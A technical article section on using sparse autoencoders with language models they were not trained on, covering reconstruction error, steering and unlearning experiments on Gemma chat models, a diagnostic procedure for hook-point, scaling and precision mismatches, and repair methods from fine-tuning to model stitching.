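Setting latents at the BOS position doesn't always ruin steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) set latents on all tokens, including BOS, and still steered Gemma 2 9B successfully, though the latents they chose may have had low values at BOS. Skipping BOS removes this uncertainty and makes results easier to compare with those from plain addition.

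### Reconstruction error and random error

Replacing an activation with its reconstruction inserts the whole error **e**, which harms the model more than expected from its length. In a 2024 test of Bloom's residual stream SAEs for GPT-2 small on 2 million tokens, the researcher replaced each activation **x** with either its reconstruction or a random vector at the same distance from **x**. They used KL divergence to measure how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from the original ones.

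The reconstructions moved the probabilities about 2.2 to 4.5 times as far as the random vectors, depending on the layer. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. The whole distribution of KL values shifted, so a few poor reconstructions didn't cause the gap between reconstructions and random vectors. Errors building up across positions don't fully explain it either, because replacing the activation at a single token with its reconstruction still moved the probabilities there more than twice as far as replacing it with a random vector.

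Lee and Heimersheim reproduced this result but argue that the random vectors were too easy a comparison. These vectors were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. They therefore generated vectors with the same covariance as real activations and used the difference between two of them as the direction of the error. They also tried the difference between two real activations.

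With these more realistic errors, most of the gap disappeared. At layer 6, SAEs with different L0 values did about as much damage as a covariance-matched error of the same length. The results varied considerably at other layers, and the paper does not explain why.

An SAE's error can change a model's output more than random noise of the same length just because of its direction. Suppose the output depends on only 100 of 1,000 dimensions. Random noise has about 10% of its squared length in those 100. If an SAE's error has 40% there, it would increase KL divergence about four times as much, because for small errors KL divergence grows roughly with the squared length in those dimensions.

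Other evidence suggests that SAE errors are structured but not bizarre. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear map from the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) measures where the model's output changes fastest as an activation is moved step by step towards a target. This happened at about step 41 when the target was a real activation or its reconstruction, but at about step 52 when the target was random. The model therefore responds to a reconstruction much as it does to a real activation.

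Lee and Heimersheim's result changes the explanation for the damage but not its size, so a user who adds random noise to estimate how much an FVU of 0.2 will hurt the model will still underestimate it. These tests ran each SAE on the model it was trained for. On a fine-tuned model, replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction may also partly undo the fine-tuning that the user wants to study, as it seemed to do in Qwen Chat.

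Keeping **e** avoids this damage but can prevent an intervention from fully removing a concept, because any part of the concept that the SAE failed to capture stays in the activation. In one test, even 64 latents left most of the refusal direction unexplained, so setting those latents to zero would leave much of that direction in place.

### Removing biology knowledge from a chat model

Farrell and colleagues used base-model Gemma Scope SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They replaced activations with reconstructions on 409,000 tokens of web text, which raised the loss by 0.863 on the base model and 0.886 on the chat model. Because these increases differ by less than 3%, they concluded that the SAEs transfer to the chat model.

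However, both increases are large. If the replacement included the BOS token, a broken attention sink could have caused much of the damage in both models and hidden a difference on ordinary tokens. The test also used web text, where a base-model SAE can look better than it does on a chat model's own replies.

The study's goal was unlearning, which here means making the model unable to answer questions about hazardous biology while leaving its other abilities intact. Farrell and colleagues took the questions from a multiple-choice benchmark and, to exclude lucky guesses, kept only those that the model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options.

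Their main method sets a latent to a fixed negative value wherever it is active and leaves other tokens alone:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} \mathbf{x} + (-c - f_j)\,\mathbf{d}_j & \text{if } f_j > 0 \\ \mathbf{x} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When unlearning edits a model only where a chosen latent is active, encoder errors change where the edit applies. A mismatch that activates the latent on unrelated text causes the edit to damage the model's output on that text, while one that keeps the latent inactive on hazardous text leaves the hazardous knowledge in place.

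The first experiment changed the value of an evolution latent in the chat version of Gemma 1 2B, using an SAE trained on that same model. On one question about bats and antibiotic resistance, the model still gave the correct answer, A, a probability above 99% when the latent was set to zero. That probability began to fall when the latent was set between −10 and −15, and by about −20 the model was over 99% confident in C. Performance on unrelated questions didn't drop even at −30. The edit made the model confident in a wrong answer, which isn't quite the same as making it forget the right one.

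This SAE was trained on the chat model, so a mismatch between base and chat models can't explain why setting the latent to zero failed. If setting a latent from a base-model SAE to zero has no effect on a chat model, that doesn't establish that the SAE failed to transfer, because the edit may be too small. When the latent is at its maximum of 10.88, setting it to −20 changes the activation almost three times as much as setting it to zero.

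One experiment on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B used an SAE trained on the base model at layer 3. The selected latents were active often on hazardous biology text and on less than about 1% of ordinary Wikipedia text. Setting 10 of these latents to negative values removed a substantial share of the correct answers, with less added loss than setting 20 or 50.

The base-model latents worked for unlearning, but less precisely than RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which fine-tunes the model's weights. At similar levels of unlearning, the SAE method did more harm than RMU to answers on unrelated subjects, although it seemed to add less loss on web text.

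In a control experiment, Farrell and colleagues still used the encoder to choose which tokens to intervene on, but pushed the activations along the decoder columns of randomly chosen latents. On Gemma 2, this made unlearning much weaker and increased the loss more, so the base model's decoder directions did have a specific effect in the chat model. On Gemma 1, random directions worked just as well, even though that SAE was trained on the chat model. Training an SAE on the model it is used on therefore doesn't guarantee meaningful interventions. The experiments don't show that base-model SAEs are better for this purpose, because they also differ in layer, latents and intervention strength.

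### Steering chat models with base-model latents

More recently, Jørgensen and Hansen steered the chat version of Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32 with Gemma Scope SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues released chat-model SAEs only for layers 9, 20 and 31, so Jørgensen and Hansen must have used base-model SAEs, although they don't discuss the mismatch.

In an earlier benchmark, SAEs had performed much worse at steering than simple alternatives. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the labels and the choice of latents were responsible. They matched latents to the tags users had given posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. They also kept only latents that scored well on a measure of how directly they affect the output, and chose a separate steering strength for each, between 100 and 575.

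A language model then rated each steered reply from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. On several of the Stack Exchange sites, the selected latents scored about as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of extra weights. Simply asking the model to include the concept still worked better.

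Steering with 100 random latents and their Neuronpedia labels gave scores about as poor as those in the earlier benchmark. The base-model SAEs came from the same suite in both cases, and better labels and better-chosen latents were enough to improve the scores, so the mismatch between base and chat models can't be the main reason they were poor. Very sparse SAEs, with an L0 of about 10, steered about as well as less sparse ones.

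This mismatch may affect steering less than it affects reading latent activations. When steering strengths are in the hundreds, small errors in f_j hardly matter, and the edit does not add the SAE's reconstruction error to the model's activations. Steering works as long as the chat model still responds to the latent's direction, even if the latent now activates on different text.

It remains unknown how much better a chat-model SAE would steer. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't test one, although Gemma Scope has one at layer 31, next to the layer 32 they used. Running their method on both the base-model and chat-model SAEs at layer 31, with the same relative strengths, would measure the difference directly.

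## Testing for mismatches and repairing them

Different mismatches can produce the same symptom. A high L0, for example, may come from an input scale that is too large, an unmasked first token or a fine-tuned host model. To find the cause, a user can start with the original model and text, where the SAE should work, and change one condition at a time.

### Reproducing the published figures

The first test is to reproduce the L0, FVU or delta loss that the trainers published. The user runs the original host model on text like the training text, with the same sequence length, precision and masking as the published evaluation. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and excluded padding, start and end tokens from the averages.

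The measured FVU is unlikely to match the reported value exactly, because trainers often don't release the text they used. In tests by Lubana and colleagues, changing only the text raised FVU by about a third, so a gap of that size needn't mean anything is wrong, but a doubled FVU needs another explanation.

The published figures also have to be precise enough to compare measurements against. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* gives L0 only as ranges, with 10–20 for "small", 30–60 for "medium" and 90–150 for "big". If an SAE's true L0 is 30, a mismatch could double the number of active latents and the measured L0 would still be in the medium range, so the user needs the exact value from the configuration file.

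If a release has no published figures, principal component analysis can serve as a rough baseline. Delisle and Tan found that SAEs with 64 active latents reconstructed activations better than 64 principal components. An SAE that does worse than a number of components similar to its number of active latents is probably receiving the wrong input.

When the figures don't match, a good first step is to try any conventions that the configuration leaves unclear, since each takes only one run. For example, in SAEBench, a benchmark with its own set of SAEs, the standard and TopK SAEs subtract the decoder bias before encoding but the JumpReLU SAEs don't, according to *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026). Of these two conventions, the one that gives the lower FVU is very likely right. The user can test activation rules in the same way, although a correct average L0 alone doesn't confirm the rule.

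### Hook point and scale

The next step is to apply the SAE to every vector of the right size within two or three layers, including the sublayer outputs. In the Pythia-70m tests by Lawson and colleagues, a one-layer mistake at least tripled FVU, so the right hook point should stand out, though probably less clearly in a larger model. Comparing the median error per token as well as FVU keeps a few outliers from skewing the result. To find out whether the trainers centred the weights of a model with LayerNorm, the user can also subtract each vector's mean and run the SAE again.

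If no hook point stands out, the scale may be wrong at all of them. The user then returns to the documented hook point, multiplies the input by a factor s, and divides the output by the same factor:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_s = \frac{1}{s}\,\text{SAE}(s\,\mathbf{x}).$$

Factors from 0.01 to 100 cover most mistakes. They should include the scaling constant and its inverse, in case the user skipped the normalization or applied it twice.

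The right scaling factor should bring both L0 and FVU close to their published values, and a specific mistake should explain it. The factor with the lowest FVU may be wrong, because a slightly larger input activates more latents, which can reduce the error. With a TopK SAE, the user has to rely on FVU and the known constants. After correcting the scale, the user should repeat the hook point sweep.

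### Position, norm and precision

If the averages are still wrong, or look right but the latents don't make sense, the user can plot the error of each token:

$$e_t = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{x}_t - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_t \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert \mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}.$$

The average of these values is the FVU. Plotting the values against position shows whether the error is concentrated at the first token or rises beyond the training length. Plotting them against activation norm reveals outliers at other positions, such as newlines and template tokens.

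A low FVU also needs checking when most of the variance lies along PC1, the first principal component. The user can remove that component from both the error and the variance. If **v** is a vector of length 1 along PC1 and P = I − **vv**ᵀ, this gives

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} = \frac{\sum \lVert P(\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}) \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert P(\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}) \rVert^2}.$$

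If the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, dividing the ordinary FVU by 1 − w₁, where w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, gives almost the same result as computing the FVU with PC1 excluded. This shortcut is unreliable for a mismatched SAE, which may reconstruct PC1 badly.

To test for a precision mismatch, the user runs the same tokens through the host model and SAE in float32 and again in the lower precision. The user needs to compare the latents on individual tokens as well as L0 and FVU, because these averages can hide rounding errors.

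### Changing the model or the text

Once the SAE works on its original model and text, the user can test the new model on the old text, the old model on the new text, and then the new model on the new text. These runs separate the effect of the weights from that of the text. All the runs should use the same variance to normalize the error. Masking the chat template's tokens in the last run shows how much of the remaining error comes from them.

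| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| FVU several times too high, L0 plausible | Neighbouring layer or wrong site | Sweep hook points |
| Almost no active latents | Input too small | Multiply the input by larger factors |
| Thousands of active latents on most tokens | Input too large, or ReLU used in place of another rule | Multiply by smaller factors; if none helps, change the rule |
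| Nearly the same latents for unrelated texts | Input to a TopK SAE far too small | Multiply the input by larger factors |
| Thousands of active latents on a few tokens | Outlier activations | Plot L0 against activation norm |
| FVU surprisingly low, latents uninformative | PC1 dominates the average | Compute FVU without PC1 |
| FVU normal on most tokens, delta loss high | Damaged attention sink | Keep the original activation at outliers |
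| Error rises along the text | Sequence too long | Score the same tokens with less text before them |
| Averages unchanged, a few latents differ | Rounding | Compare latents in float32 |
| Error rises on new text, even on the old model | Unfamiliar text | Run the old model on both texts |
| Error rises on the new model, even on old text | Changed weights | Run both models on the old text |
| Reconstruction good, labels don't fit | Changed or inaccurate labels | Run the label's examples through both models |

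### An invented example

Suppose a user wants to study the chat version of a 24-layer model with a JumpReLU SAE trained on the output of block 12 of the base model. The SAE's published L0 is 64 and its FVU is 0.18. The user has to divide the activations by their root mean square norm before passing them to the SAE. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Test | L0 | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt, base model and original text | 30 | 0.52 |
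| Output of block 10 | 26 | 0.64 |
| Output of block 11 | 30 | 0.52 |
| Output of block 12 | 41 | 0.31 |
| Output of block 13 | 52 | 0.47 |
| Block 12, input × 0.5 | 15 | 0.56 |
| Block 12, input × 1.5 | 64 | 0.18 |
| Block 12, input × 2 | 95 | 0.17 |
| Block 12, input × 4 | 410 | 0.74 |

The first attempt gives the same figures as the output of block 11 because the user had read entry 12 of Hugging Face's `hidden_states`, which is the input to block 12. Reading the output of block 12 instead lowers FVU to 0.31, but L0 is still too low.

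Multiplying the input by 1.5 restores both published figures. A factor of 2 gives a slightly lower FVU, but L0 is far too high. The user had included the BOS token when estimating the normalization constant, and its norm is 36 times the usual one. In sequences of 1,024 tokens, this makes the constant too large by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1{,}023 + 36^2}{1{,}024}} \approx 1.5.$$

The plots of error against position and norm show no further problem, and float32 and bfloat16 give nearly the same latents. The user then changes the text and the model, with the constant corrected:

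| Model | Text | L0 | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Original | 64 | 0.18 |
| Base | Conversations | 66 | 0.24 |
| Chat | Original | 70 | 0.21 |
| Chat | Conversations | 76 | 0.29 |
| Chat | Conversations, template tokens masked | 74 | 0.26 |

Changing only the text adds 0.06 to FVU, and changing only the weights adds 0.03. Changing both adds 0.11, but masking the template removes 0.03 of that. Training a new SAE on the chat model with the original text would therefore fix only a small part of the problem. Fine-tuning the SAE on the chat model's conversations would be better.

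### What passing the tests proves

If the figures match, the SAE is probably receiving the kind of activations it needs, but this doesn't prove that its latents correspond to anything the model represents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well common measures support the conclusion that they do.

One experiment used artificial activations generated from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 directions were active at a time, some far more often than others. Four kinds of SAE were trained on these activations, each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequently active.

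When the directions were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while a BatchTopK SAE found only 3 of the 3,200 despite explaining about 67% of the variance. The true directions in real activations are unknown, so a user can't check whether a downloaded SAE has the same problem. The artificial directions were also active independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text.

Tests on real activations compared trained SAEs with baselines that had random parts. One baseline had its decoder directions fixed at random values, and another had its encoder directions fixed the same way. A "soft-frozen" baseline could adjust its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

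| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing score measures how accurately one latent predicts a concept, such as a text's language or topic. Guessing would give 0.5. The editing test replaces latent values for one subject with those for another, for example to make the model say that Paris is in Japan but that people there still speak French. The researchers also had a language model describe latents and then predict from each description which texts would activate the latent. These predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

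The soft-frozen baseline can still learn a good deal, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can reach 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to that point. Raising the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the reachable 0.6 to about 0.31. With that change, the editing score fell only to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637, so the baseline's room to learn doesn't explain away the result.

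Reconstruction is better than probing or editing at detecting a bad fit, though it can't show that the latents are meaningful. In 30 comparisons across three layers in two models, Korznikov and colleagues found that fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the baselines every time, but did significantly better at probing in only 21 and at editing in only 20. They describe their results as a criticism of current measures rather than a judgment on SAEs, and recommend training the same baselines alongside any new design and comparing them on each measure separately.

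### Repairs without training

The table lists the possible repairs roughly in order of cost.

| Repair | Training tokens | Tested on a mismatch? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the configuration | None | Usually exact once the cause is known |
| Mask positions | None | Yes, with outliers on chat models |
| Re-estimate constants or thresholds | None | Rescaling only, on a chat model |
| Add a second SAE for the errors | Depends on the text | Designed for unfamiliar text |
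| Fine-tune the SAE | 5 million in one test | Yes, from base to chat model |
| Fine-tune with KL divergence | 15–25 million | No |
| Add adapters to the host model | 15 million in the main tests | No |
| Map activations between models | Varies | Between model sizes, not base and chat |
| Train a new SAE | Usually hundreds of millions | Yes |

Correcting a wrong hook point, bias convention or scaling constant removes the cause of the mismatch and leaves the SAE unchanged. The user should make these corrections before training the SAE further, because training may otherwise adapt it to the mistake, lowering FVU while making the old feature labels less reliable.

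Masking outliers is enough for reading latents on the remaining tokens. Where PC1 distorts a ranking of important latents, Delisle and Tan found that excluding latents aligned with PC1 from the ranking also works. The remaining top latents matched between training runs about as well as the top latents of SAEs retrained without PC1.

Re-estimating a scaling constant takes only a sample of activations, as long as the user excludes the same tokens the trainers did. Re-estimating thresholds is riskier. If a latent was active on 0.4% of the original tokens, the user could set its threshold at the 99.6th percentile of its values on the new tokens. This restores its frequency, but the threshold would be too high if the new text really contained more of the concept. Multiplying all thresholds by one factor until L0 matches avoids this problem, but it can't correct latents that have drifted by different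 amounts. When Lieberum and colleagues rescaled a chat model's activations, L0 fell without improving the trade-off between sparsity and error.

### Training on the new activations

If the SAE works on familiar text but misses concepts in a specialized subject, a user can add a second SAE and leave the first unchanged. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) proposes training the new SAE on text from that subject to predict the first SAE's reconstruction error:

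$$\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \approx W'_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma\left(W'_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}'_{\text{enc}}\right).$$

Adding this prediction to the first SAE's output gives the full reconstruction. The old latents keep their directions and values, and the new latents help reconstruct what the old ones missed. However, adding latents can't correct an old latent that now activates in the wrong contexts.

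Fine-tuning an SAE changes its original latents. In the 2024 transfer tests, researchers fine-tuned a base-model SAE on 5 million tokens of activations from Mistral 7B Instruct. The resulting SAE reconstructed the activations about as well as one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, with a lower L0. The evaluation included the outliers that had caused the original SAE to fail.

Fine-tuning saved less in training updates than in tokens because it used batches of 256 activations instead of 4,096. It made about 20,000 updates, compared with 195,000 for training from scratch. This was the researchers' first attempt, so better settings might improve the result.

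The training and test text both came from The Pile, so fine-tuning the SAE repaired a mismatch in the model's weights and outliers, not in the text. The base-model SAE already worked fairly well on ordinary tokens, and much of the improvement may have come from learning to reconstruct a few outlier directions. The researchers didn't check whether the fine-tuned latents were as interpretable as those trained from scratch.

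McDougall and colleagues used the same approach for Gemma Scope 2, but fine-tuned each base-model SAE on the matching chat model's own replies, so the SAEs adapted to both the changed weights and the new text. They explain that starting from the base-model SAE makes training converge faster, stabilizes L0 and lets the base and chat SAEs be compared directly.

Every base-model SAE in the suite has a chat version, so Gemma 3 users can download one instead of repairing a mismatch. They can also compare each latent in the chat version with the base-model latent it started from. A high cosine similarity between the two decoder directions suggests that the old label may still apply, but users need to check it on conversations.

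The published evaluations of Gemma Scope 2 mostly use pretraining text, so they don't measure how much fine-tuning improves reconstruction of the chat models' replies. A direct test would run the base-model and chat-model versions of one SAE on the same replies.

### Reducing the effect on predictions

Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes reconstruction error, including error that hardly affects the host model's predictions. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, added the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE:

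$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\text{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}{\text{KL}}.$$

The training code recalculates α, the weight on the KL divergence, for each batch and treats it as fixed when updating the SAE. If the squared error is 2 and the KL divergence is 0.01, α is 200, so both terms contribute equally to the loss. Training on KL divergence alone made the squared error much worse, because very different activations can lead to similar predictions.

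In tests on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, 25 million tokens of this training closed 20–50% of the loss gap, which would reduce a delta loss of 0.20 to between 0.10 and 0.16. The method worked less well at K = 20, where training hadn't fully converged.

Karvonen also tried methods that take less compute than full fine-tuning. Training a rank-2 adapter on the SAE, which allows only a very restricted change to its weight matrices, gave more than half of the benefit of full fine-tuning. Adding small layers after the SAE gave about 60%. Adding them to a fully fine-tuned SAE brought little further improvement, which suggests that the methods correct much of the same error.

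Lower loss didn't always make the latents more useful. Fine-tuned ReLU SAEs did better at probing and editing but worse at removing misleading associations from a classifier. TopK SAEs showed smaller, mixed changes. All these tests used each SAE on the model it was trained on, so they don't show how well fine-tuning an SAE repairs a mismatch. For an SAE used on a chat model, the target should be that model's own predictions, or training could favour reconstructions that undo the model's chat fine-tuning.

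Another approach is to keep the SAE fixed and change the host model. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, added small trainable matrices to the model's attention and MLP weights and kept the original weights fixed. Training the new matrices to reduce KL divergence on 15 million tokens closed 30–55% of the loss gap for Gemma Scope SAEs.

The improvement was larger with several SAEs spliced in at once. With seven Llama Scope SAEs in Llama 3.1 8B, the loss fell from 7.83 to 2.78. This makes the method attractive for studying connections between layers.

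Adapting the model to the SAE is a poor repair for a mismatch. With JumpReLU SAEs, the researchers adapted only the layers after the SAE, because changing earlier layers could also change L0. The SAE therefore receives the same input and activates the same latents as before. Delta loss falls, but FVU and any wrong labels stay the same. The user is also no longer studying the original model.

### Mapping one model's activations to another's

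If two models represent concepts in similar ways, a linear map may translate between their activations. Suppose an SAE belongs to model A and the user wants to apply it to model B. The user runs both models on the same text and fits two maps:

$$\mathbf{x}_A \approx P\mathbf{x}_B + \mathbf{p}, \qquad \mathbf{x}_B \approx Q\mathbf{x}_A + \mathbf{q}.$$

Multiplying these into the SAE gives a version that works directly on model B:

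$$W'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}P, \qquad \mathbf{b}'_{\text{enc}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}} + W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{p},$$

$$W'_{\text{dec}} = QW_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathbf{b}'_{\text{dec}} = Q\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \mathbf{q}.$$

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested SAE transfer between smaller and larger models from the same family. Without further training, SAEs transferred from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B had a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.21–0.42, which was better than random but clearly worse than an SAE trained on the larger model. One reason is that the transferred SAE can span at most 2,304 of the larger model's dimensions.

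The transferred SAE was more useful as a starting point for training. On a pair of Pythia models, training from it reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than training from scratch, counting the computation used to fit the maps. For very small SAEs, fitting the maps took more computation than the transfer saved.

A base model and its chat version have the same number of dimensions, so the map wouldn't have the same limit. But it could still remove what makes the chat model different. If a chat activation contains a new direction with no counterpart in the base model, the best map to the base activation ignores it. The transferred SAE might then give familiar latents and labels while missing the effects of fine-tuning. The study did not include that case. The method also doesn't extend easily to OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, because their normalization changes with each token.

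### Training a new SAE

When the mismatch is too large, or the study depends on concepts that the old dictionary lacks, training a new SAE may be the best option. The compute needed for one SAE on a small model can be manageable. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on 500 million tokens in about 12 hours on a single A100 GPU. At that rate, fine-tuning on 5 million tokens would take about seven minutes, though smaller batches would make it slower.

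The new SAE should be trained on the model, text, sequence lengths and tokens that the user plans to study. Its latents will need new labels, even if some resemble latents in the old SAE. Delisle and Tan found that when two SAEs were trained on the same model and data but started from different random weights, only 44–68% of latents in one had a match in the other. Fine-tuning the old SAE is therefore better for following particular latents from the base model to the chat model, because each latent keeps its index in the dictionary and the user can measure how much it has changed.
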